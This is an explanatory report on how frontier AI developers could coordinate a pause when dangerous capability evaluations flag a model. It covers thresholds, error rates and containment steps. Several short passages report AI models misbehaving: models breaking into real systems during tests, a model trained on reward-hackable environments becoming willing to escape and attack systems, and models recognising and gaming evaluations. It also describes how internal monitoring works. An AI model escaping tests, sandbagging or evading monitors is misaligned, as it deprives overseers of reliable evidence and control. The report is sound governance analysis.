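# How frontier AI developers can coordinate when evaluations reveal dangerous capabilities

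## The problem, the proposal and the basic terms

Coordinated pausing is a proposed arrangement among the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. If one company's tests show that a model can do something very dangerous, several companies stop related work and resume only when they have met set conditions. Alaga and Schuett worked out the idea in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

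A company may be partway through training a model, or about to release one, when its testers find that the model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Two or three rivals are training models of similar size with similar methods, and they may be weeks or months from the same result. The company has to decide what to stop, whom to tell and when to resume. Its decision will address only part of the danger, because it controls only its own models.

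### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It is not always clear which companies qualify. Alaga and Schuett take their definition of a frontier model from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). Under this definition, a frontier model comes close to, or exceeds, the average capabilities of the best existing models, and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that calculating this average would require many judgement calls.

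A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues list nine kinds of ability worth testing for, including breaking into computer systems, helping to acquire weapons, manipulating people, building new AI systems and spreading copies of itself. They distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do, which requires a different kind of test. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it acts against its developers' intentions. A model that refuses every harmful request can therefore still fail the evaluation.

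Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capability, such as limits on who may use the model, filters that block harmful requests, and protection of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers the model has learned, and anyone who copies them can run it. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each framework covers only the developer's own models and need not require any response to a rival's test result.

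### Capability, vulnerability, incident

Public discussion of AI safety often runs together three sorts of bad news that call for quite different responses.

A dangerous capability is something harmful a model can do without safeguards, so testers may switch off its filters to look for one. A model can have such a capability before it has harmed anyone or left the company's servers. A vulnerability is a gap in the safeguards, such as wording that gets a harmful request past the filter or weak security on the machines that store the weights. An incident is an event that caused harm or nearly did, such as someone using the model in an attack, the model breaking into a system without authorization, or an employee stopping either just in time.

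A developer can often patch a vulnerability, but the capability behind it stays in the model's weights, where another vulnerability could expose it. After an incident, there are people to help and events to reconstruct. When testing reveals a dangerous capability, no one has been harmed, there is often no quick fix, and outsiders have no way of noticing, so a developer can keep it quiet much more easily than a vulnerability or an incident.

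Even specialists mix dangerous capabilities, vulnerabilities and accidents. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023), a survey of experts on how AI companies should behave, listed evaluations separately from the reporting of "accidents and near misses", but its entry on bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) put vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities in the same sentence. Coordinated pausing responds to dangerous capabilities, whereas some of the systems that companies and governments have built for sharing bad news respond to vulnerabilities and accidents.

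### Why one company's response may not be enough

The discovering developer, meaning the company whose evaluation first finds the dangerous capability, can on its own stop training, keep the model off the market and secure the model's weights. These steps address only the model known to be dangerous, not similar models at other companies, which Alaga and Schuett expect to develop similar capabilities. They think most developers would hold back a model of their own that had failed its tests, but they are less confident that a company would hold back its model because a competitor's had failed.

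A company that stops also loses money and market position, and if it stops alone, it bears the whole loss. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer who studies competition and AI policy, describes how each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that the responsible thing is to keep going. He quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. If the new front-runner is less cautious, the pause may make things worse.

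The governments that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) also state that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

The case for coordination is stronger when developers are closer to one another in capability. A developer with a year's lead could stop for two months to study the problem and still be first to the next model, so it might not need anyone's cooperation. If its lead were only three weeks, the same pause would put it behind a competitor that may not have run the test at all. In either case, pausing alone still has some value because it gives the developer time to study a real dangerous model.

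### Where the idea came from

The best-known early call for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's then-new GPT-4 for at least six months. The request was not tied to test results. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) explained that the request did not extend to all AI research or to systems already on the market.

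The letter's web page shows 31,810 signatures, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to the problem just described, since no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Another weakness in the design was that the letter set the start of the pause by date and its scope by comparison with one model, so a lab that thought its next model harmless had no specific finding to address.

Work on dangerous capability evaluations supplied the missing trigger. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early access to the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The team, which later became METR, tested the model for dangerous capabilities and concluded that the version it saw did not have them. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that sufficiently concerning results should lead a developer to delay a planned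 training run or pause one already under way. The developer could then study why the capability emerged, change its training methods, or settle for a smaller model. This advice was for the developer with the concerning result and left open what its competitors should do.

In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett addressed that question with a five-step scheme. Developers evaluate their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research. Other developers are then notified of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the developer whose model failed contains it, investigates the capability and puts safeguards in place, with outside help if needed. Work resumes only when it meets a safety threshold, the set of conditions for starting again.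 The scheme has four versions, ranging from voluntary pausing under public pressure to a legal duty to pause.

Alaga and Schuett outline the proposal clearly but leave its hardest parts unspecified. They decline to say where the danger threshold should lie, meaning the level of capability or the test result at which a developer must act. They also leave open how alike two models must be to count as "similar", which determines who has to stop. They acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they expect, and they base their expectations on "abstract plausibility considerations".

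### What the expert survey supports

The closest their paper comes to evidence of support is the survey mentioned above, on which Schuett was also lead author. He and his colleagues invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied in April and May 2023. They rated statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of the respondents, 98% agreed that labs should run dangerous capability evaluations. Alaga and Schuett report that 93% favoured pausing when a lab finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the survey's table gives 92.2%, or 47 people, with two against.

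This is limited evidence of agreement on when to pause, because respondents could interpret "sufficiently" differently. Someone who would pause only on the brink of catastrophe and someone who would pause over a model that can write a good phishing email could both have chosen "strongly agree". Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that abstract wording probably raised agreement overall, and that they did not specify when or how a lab should act.

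The statement concerned a lab pausing its own development. Respondents did not rate the idea of pausing because of a competitor's finding, and Schuett and colleagues list the feasibility of coordinated pausing as an open question. Two other statements dealt more directly with relations between rivals. About 96% of respondents wanted labs to report accidents and near misses to state actors and to other labs. Only 42% of the 38 people who answered wanted labs to notify one another before deploying powerful models, the lowest support for any of the fifty statements. Notice of a failed evaluation falls somewhere between those two, but we can't tell where from the survey.

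The sample was also small, and the researchers chose whom to invite. They acknowledge that their list probably leaned towards experts they already knew. About half the respondents worked at AI labs, whose staff would have to carry out any pause. They supported pausing less than the other respondents did, averaging 1.4 against 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups this small, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

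The survey is decent evidence that, in 2023, specialists close to the subject accepted the principle behind the scheme's first two steps. It provides almost no evidence about whether they accepted the step in which rivals also stop.

### Pausing and pacing

Pacing means slowing the general rate of capability progress, whether or not a model has failed a particular evaluation. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the leading labs endorsed a slower pace in September.

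A company could pace its work even if all its models passed every test. The employees are concerned that automated AI research will speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results, and no single evaluation marks when that happens. Coordinated pausing, by contrast, starts with a specific finding and ends when developers have dealt with it. Someone could consistently favour either approach and reject the other. For example, a person who isn't worried about fast progress in general might still want every developer to stop if a model became able to design a pathogen.

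In practice, pausing and pacing would overlap. Frontier models are general-purpose, so a developer that stops training one because of its skill in biology also stops its progress in mathematics and programming. If the danger threshold were low enough for models to cross it several times a year, a pausing scheme would in effect be a pacing scheme. Companies do not always distinguish the two terms either. *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed an option "to slow or temporarily pause" development. The company tied the proposal to the speed of AI progress in general.

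### Whether any such duty is now in force

None of the main agreements that developers signed in 2026 appears to oblige several of them to stop work because of one developer's finding.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House accord of 29 September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls in place a month later. Each company takes these steps internally, and the pledges remain voluntary.

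Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but Google and Meta did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports promises of shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but no shared limits on risk. Without shared limits, companies have no agreed way to interpret one another's failed tests. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, also spoke of better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, but this may not cover a capability that a developer finds in testing before an incident occurs.

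A statute could create the duty directly. In June 2026, Felstead saw no sign that one was imminent in the United States. A complete answer would also have to cover the terms of the European Union's AI Act, US state laws, the commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and the information-sharing agreement of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

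## Deciding that a model has crossed a danger threshold

A coordinated pause begins when one company judges that its model has crossed a danger threshold. Alaga and Schuett explain that this threshold is hard to set because a high one would keep pauses rare, as they should be given how intrusive pausing is, but could miss a dangerous model, which would defeat the purpose of the scheme. Developers have already set their own thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks, and a shared scheme would have to start from those.

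### How developers build a threshold

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help cause a catastrophe, so developers test for a proxy. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* explains most explicitly how to choose a proxy for a given catastrophe, for example in its treatment of cyberattacks.

Meta starts from an outcome it wants to prevent, such as a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or major financial loss. It then describes a scenario that could lead to that outcome, in which an AI system helps someone break into a network with ordinary defences for much less money or time than it would take without such AI. Meta then works out which capabilities the model would need in that scenario, such as running a break-in from start to finish without setting off alarms.

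The first test is a set of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to exploit a flaw in a small, lightly defended system to find a hidden piece of text. A high score is a bad result, and Meta's cut-off is 75% in any category of puzzle, where the score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is easier to reach than it sounds, because a model that solves a puzzle only 13% of the time has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Allowing ten attempts is still sensible, since an attacker can usually try again.

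If a model reaches the cut-off, Meta gives it harder tests, such as breaking into a network of several machines with standard defences, or finding and exploiting a critical flaw in widely used software. Until it finishes these tests, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" risk and doesn't deploy it as planned. The rating becomes final if, for example, the model completes one of the realistic network attacks without triggering an alert.

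Any of these steps can fail. A model might solve puzzles well but fail against a real company's network, or the scenario might leave out the attack that someone eventually tries. Tests are further from the real danger in biology, because evaluators can't ask volunteers to complete a weapon. For biology, Meta relies on automated tests, probing by experts and human studies, and compares the model's performance with that of specialists where it can.

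Developers also have to decide how much margin to leave below a threshold, because a low score may only mean that the testers failed to elicit, or bring out, what the model can do. Meta may test a version that it has trained not to refuse requests. In tests where the model acts on its own, Meta supplies suitable tools, lets the model work until its performance levels off, and checks the transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix. However, when Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its safety policy, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

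A developer also needs a safety margin because models improve between tests. Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company dropped the number in October 2024 because it could not predict the right buffer with confidence. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" a little below the level the company considers critical, so that a model does not reach that level unnoticed before the next assessment. The company may move an alert earlier if progress speeds up, or later if a model sets it off but still seems far from the critical level. These adjustments are reasonable engineering, but they make the alerts awkward as a trigger for other companies, which could not tell whether Google DeepMind had moved a threshold for technical reasons or for its own convenience.

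### The thresholds now in force

The table compares the main thresholds at four developers. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, and Google DeepMind's come from the 17 April version of its own framework. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 edition of its *Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting that document because its models were nearing or reaching the document's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

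| Developer | Biology | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower level: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Higher level: replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon. | No threshold in its table. | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. |
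| OpenAI | High: helps a novice create a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a dangerous new one, or makes a threat without human help. | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and runs new kinds of attack on such targets. | High: equals a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research, or delivers a generation's progress in a fifth of the 2024 time. |
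| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A lower level covers significant harm. | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. | Has already accelerated AI progress substantially, or could automate the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost. |
| Meta | Substantially contributes to a scenario, from small unskilled groups using known weapons to well-resourced experts developing new ones. | Substantially contributes to a major break-in, the exploitation of unknown flaws, or fraud on a large scale. | No threshold of its own. Autonomous research counts as one route to losing control of AI. |

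The four companies come closest to agreeing on biology. All of them worry about a model that helps people of modest skill or means to cause mass harm, and they could probably agree on a description of it. But developers of leading models already cannot rule out that their models give such help. A shared pause at that level would have begun in 2025 and might never have ended, so a useful trigger would have to be set higher, at help with new kinds of weapon, where the companies' definitions differ. Anthropic's test is whether the model can replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Meta's is whether it meaningfully accelerates a well-resourced group, which seems much easier to meet. Google DeepMind has no higher level in this domain.

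The gap is clearer in cyber, where Anthropic's table has no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical level. If Anthropic were warned that a rival's model had reached that level, none of its commitments would require it to act, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover.

AI research is harder still, because each company measures it against its own staff or its own rate of progress. If automation made AI progress three times as fast, that would probably cross Anthropic's threshold, which requires a doubling, but not OpenAI's Critical measure of speed, which requires a factor of five. Google DeepMind's "substantially" could be read either way. To explain a doubling, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training runs use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate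 means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic has revised its wording twice since February and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Google DeepMind's measure of acceleration would also trigger a pause too late to prevent acceleration from starting, because a model meets it only once it "has been used" to speed up research. Anthropic counts expected as well as observed acceleration, which gives more warning but requires more judgement.

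Companies also differ in what they rate. Meta rates a model together with a plan for releasing it, so the same model can be high risk if anyone may download its weights and moderate risk if Meta keeps it on its own servers. A rival that hears only that Meta rated a model high risk doesn't know whether to worry about its own model.

Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, which keeps them stable as rivals advance. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for one company assessing its own contribution, but it works against a pausing scheme because a rival's dangerous model becomes a reason to go ahead. Anthropic may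 use a similar argument, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve any decision in which the argument plays a major part.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' frameworks, some in older editions, and lists capability thresholds as the first element they share. The frameworks mostly lack a fixed test for whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide this, and Meta has no set list of evaluations that it applies to every model. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The same criticism applies to the other developers to some degree.

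The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ between companies. Meta restricts deployment of a model it rates high, and both deployment and development of one it rates critical. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing if safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but its current policy has no such unconditional promise. Four companies could therefore agree that a model had crossed a threshold and still disagree about whether anyone had to stop.

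### Danger shown and danger not ruled out

A developer can wait until its tests show that a model is dangerous, or act as soon as it can no longer show that the model is safe. The choice between these two standards has decided most of the important cases so far.

Anthropic moved to the more cautious rule in October 2024. It began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than checking whether the model had failed certain tests chosen in advance. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not make that case for chemical and biological weapons, so it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections even though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. These protections include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, along with stronger protection of the model's weights.

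OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. In June 2025 it had described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold in biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as having reached that threshold. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was acting as a precaution.

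The rule has since become common. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that before releasing the model in July 2026, Meta could not rule out that it met the company's high threshold in both biology and cyber when run without safeguards. Meta added safeguards, judged that they reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and released the model.

These cases are good evidence that developers will accept an uncertain finding that requires filters, testing and security work. But all three releases went ahead, so the cases are poor evidence that developers would accept an uncertain finding that stopped a release. A company's own threshold also binds it only loosely. Earlier in May 2025, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the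 filters, and that a few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. That may well be right, but a company that sets both the trigger and the required response can loosen either one as a model approaches the trigger, and rivals that had agreed to stop on that trigger would want a say in such changes.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal testing, it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cyber. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold. Had the company waited for that conclusion before acting, Astra would have spent another 25 days in training and internal use under weaker controls.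 One confirmed alarm is little evidence of how often such alarms are right, but it shows that confirmation can take weeks even when a company is testing its own model.

The cautious rule may end up applying to every model, because fewer tests can demonstrate safety as models improve. Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026 when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6's ability to do AI research. It determined that the model had not crossed the threshold in force at the time, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it liked. So it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, the kind of analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. A report is a manageable precaution, but if the rule had instead required several companies to pause whenever they could not rule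 out danger, it would have come close to stopping them indefinitely.

### What error rates do to a shared trigger

Whether developers correctly identify dangerous models depends heavily on the quality of the test. Suppose they test 1,000 models, of which 20 (2%) are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would flag 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones.

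An evaluation that flags 18 of 20 dangerous models and 49 of 980 safe ones raises 67 alarms, of which only 18, or 27%, are correct. This share is low because safe models are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones.

Suppose the developers add a second, independent test with the same error rates and raise the alarm only if a model fails both. On average, they now flag 16.2 dangerous models (90% of 18) and 2.45 safe ones (5% of 49). About 87% of the alarms are true, but the developers miss 3.8 dangerous models instead of 2. They could instead raise the alarm if a model fails either test, which is roughly what "cannot rule out" means.

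| Rule for raising the alarm | Dangerous models caught, of 20 | Safe models flagged, of 980 | Alarms that are true | Chance of a false alarm among 20 safe models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 18 | 49 | 27% | 64% |
| Fails both tests | 16.2 | 2.45 | 87% | 5% |
| Fails either test | 19.8 | 95.6 | 17% | 87% |

The last column matters most for coordination. If developers test 20 safe models in a year, the chance that a single test clears all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If five developers produce four of these models each, each developer has a 19% chance of a false alarm from its own models that year. Under a shared trigger, each must also pause for the other four companies' false alarms, and few boards would agree to raise their chance of an unnecessary pause from 19% to 64%.

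How sure a developer should be before it acts depends on the cost of acting. In the simplest case, where a measure would prevent all of the harm, the measure is worth taking if the probability of danger exceeds its cost divided by the size of the harm. If the harm is 100 units, extra filters that cost 1 unit are worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 1%. A pause by one company that costs 10 units requires a chance above 10%, and a pause by five companies that costs 50 units requires a chance above 50%. An alarm that is right 27% of the time would therefore justify a pause by the developer that discovered the danger but not by the other four, while one that is right 87% of the time would justify a pause by all five.

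The numbers are made up, but they support a two-stage trigger. If a model failed a first test, its developer would have to hold it back, much as Meta's provisional "high" rating requires. Other developers would have to stop only if a second test confirmed the result. Waiting for the second test would cause delay, and that test would wrongly clear some dangerous models. A scheme could reduce this risk by keeping the hold in place until the developer had explained why the tests disagreed.

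The share of models assumed to be dangerous, 2% in the original example, should rise once one developer has confirmed a capability, because similar models are then much more likely to have it. If half of them do, a single test of 1,000 models flags 450 dangerous ones and 25 safe ones, so 95% of alarms are true. But nearly 10% of the models that pass are dangerous, compared with about 0.2% in the original example. A rival that receives a confirmed warning therefore shouldn't take much comfort from having passed the same test the month before.

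### Why the scores are hard to trust

Real tests don't come with known error rates, and three problems make the rates hard even to estimate.

A test score stops measuring general ability if the questions, or close copies of them, get into the model's training data. Memorising answers about pathogens makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and practising refusals of the exact requests in a safety test makes it look better behaved than it is. This can happen without cheating, because test questions spread across the internet and developers train on tasks that resemble the ones they want their models to do well on.

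Another problem is that a model may recognise when it is being tested, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. Social9's *Meta Launches Muse Spark*, a secondary account, reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found a high rate of it in Muse Spark, the predecessor of Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's framework treats this ability and the ability to change behaviour selectively during tests as risks in their own right, because together they could make test results useless for predicting what a model does in use. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet its standard on misaligned models, because they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

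A model can recognise a test without gaming it. Gaming is the most immediate worry for tests of what a model tends to do, because the model would only have to behave well while someone was watching. To fool a dangerous capability evaluation, it would have to underperform convincingly over many tasks and attempts. Signs that a model knew it was being tested are therefore weaker grounds for doubting a capability score than for doubting a result about its tendencies. They give reason to doubt only low capability scores, which count as passes, because a model that breaks into the test network has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time.

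The most common problem may be that tests get too easy. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. A perfect score shows that a model can do at least what the test requires, but not how much more it can do. Two models that both score 100% could differ widely in ability, so a developer would learn almost nothing from the tie about whether its own model is "similar" to a rival's. Companies increasingly say that they can't rule a capability out, partly because they have run out of tests that can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

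Developers replace their tests, which makes it harder to compare models over time. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report released with the model, saying it had updated some of its alignment evaluations. It put the new results in an appendix. Reporting both sets of results is good practice. A shared trigger would also require someone to decide, ideally before the results are known, whether failing the new version of a test counts as failing the old one.

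### Private tests and outside replication

Developers usually guard against training to the test by keeping the test secret. Meta withholds certain capability, refusal and behaviour tests from the teams that train its models. This makes it less likely that a model will train on the tests by accident or that a team will tune it to pass them. But outsiders have to take the company's word for what the tests contained and how the model did.

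An outside body could hold the test instead and run it on several companies' models. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the people who create and maintain an evaluation need not be the ones who run it. A common private test would also partly solve the comparison problem, since a failure would mean the same thing at every company. But people would have more reason to leak a shared test, and a flaw in it would affect every company's results, so the body would need to replace questions regularly and keep some in reserve.

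Outside replication addresses the error rates more directly because it supplies the second test. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. Anthropic plans for outside experts to review its risk reports, a practice it calls an experiment, and asks that these experts understand how evaluations can mislead. It currently requires a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed its AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

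Replication helps more when the second test differs more from the first. Suppose that half of the 49 safe models that the first test flagged were flagged because of a flaw that both tests share, such as leaked questions. The second test then repeats that half of the false alarms and clears nearly all the rest, leaving about 26 instead of 2.45. The share of alarms that are true falls from 87% to 39%, below the 50% that justified a pause by five companies in the example. An evaluator that reruns the developer's tasks with the developer's tools may catch arithmetic mistakes, but it will tend to reproduce errors from shared flaws. The evaluator therefore needs its own tasks and its own attempts at elicitation, and enough access to the model to make them work.

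Confirming that a model is dangerous also takes time. Anthropic asks its reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, and OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its own suspicion about Astra. A developer that waits for a second opinion before asking rivals to stop should expect to spend about a month holding a model that it believes may be dangerous.

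## What the developer stops, contains and secures first

A developer that suspects a dangerous capability has to confirm the result, limit who can use the model, protect its weights and decide what work to stop. Confirmation should start first, but it took OpenAI 25 days with Astra, so the developer has to start the other steps before it finishes. If the alarm turns out to be false, the developer can restore access in a day, but it can't get stolen weights back.

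### The first days

Confirming a result requires more tests, which can themselves be dangerous. Evaluators switch off the model's safeguards and push it to do the harmful thing, which Alaga and Schuett compare to gain-of-function research, where scientists may make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models, running without cyber safeguards, had got into real computer systems during tests. A misconfigured test environment at an outside evaluator had left the models connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. The pauses were reasonable, but a company that stops its cyber evaluations loses its main way of finding out how dangerous a model is.

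Anthropic restarted the evaluations under new rules. Evaluators should disconnect the test environment from the internet by default and, before the real test, have the model try to escape from the environment under close supervision. A monitor should end any run in which the model goes beyond its permitted targets. Evaluators should also check that the task is solvable, because a model that can't finish a task as intended often tries another way. These rules make the tests safer and the results easier to interpret, since a model that finds the answer through a badly configured server may not have the skill the test was meant to measure.

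Limiting access includes restricting and monitoring use by the company's own staff and software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that from 7 August, when the company first suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, it monitored every use of Astra with access to tools, in addition to training and tests. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that examine the whole run. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

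Protecting the weights takes longer. In early April 2026, Anthropic began cutting the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave each team criteria to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer. A developer that starts such work only after an evaluation reveals dangerous capabilities could spend most of a short pause with the model still protected only by the old defences. Alaga and Schuett think developers may eventually need security good enough to keep out nation states, which no company could build in a few weeks.

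### The four activities to pause

Alaga and Schuett would have the developer pause development, deployment, access to similar models it has already released, and publication of related research.

Pausing development means stopping any training of the model that failed its evaluation and postponing planned runs. The same applies to similar models, which might develop the capability too. The developer loses time against its rivals, and its computers stand idle unless it has other work for them. Shevlane and colleagues, cited by Alaga and Schuett, therefore advise developers to line up other projects in advance and not to commit to release dates.

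Their rule covers fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose, and training on human feedback. But they also list both as ways to make the model safer during the pause. The scheme therefore has to allow some training, and someone has to judge whether each run is for safety or performance, even though many runs improve both.

It would make little sense for a developer to stop training a model because it is dangerous and then deploy it. Alaga and Schuett expect that pausing deployment could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. However, Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a delay on 30 November 2026, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a pause, and investors may have assumed that this one would be short.

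A developer also has reason to restrict models already on the market, because a similar model may have the same capability unnoticed, especially if the new result came from better testing and not from a better model. This is harder because customers have built products on the released model and bear much of the cost of restricting it. Restriction becomes impossible once a developer has published the weights, so Alaga and Schuett would bar participating developers from publishing the weights of frontier models. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August 2026 concerned unreleased models, and neither company mentioned withdrawing an older one.

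Withholding related research keeps other groups from quickly building models with the same capability. Alaga and Schuett are less certain that the developer should also stop the research itself. A broad rule against publishing, however, would also hold back warnings. In August, Anthropic described deliberately training a model on 80 flawed training environments, most or all of which rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, the model became willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. A ban on publishing anything related to models that hack could have covered this experiment, even though other developers could use the findings to avoid the same fault.

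### Use inside the company

Alaga and Schuett's list does not separately cover the developer's own use of the model, which can cause harm before any release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work before it resumed. It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, which makes sense because investigators need to run the model they are studying.

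Employees can also misuse an unreleased model, and a model that writes much of a company's code can affect later models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the possibility that a widely used internal system could manipulate its successors' training or the evidence the company uses to judge their safety.

Yet company policies have mostly tied restrictions to release. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, but it requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. More recently, Anthropic has restricted internal use. It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose statement Johnson quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier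 model to address security* (2026). It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Fourteen days would not have been enough for OpenAI to confirm its suspicion about Astra, but Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

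### Responses short of a full pause

A full pause is expensive, and some dangers don't require one. The right response depends on how the harm would occur.

| Response | Danger it reduces | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delay public release | Misuse by the public | Theft, misuse by staff, harmful actions by the model during training or internal use |
| Release to selected users | Most misuse by the public | The same, plus weak security or misuse at the partners |
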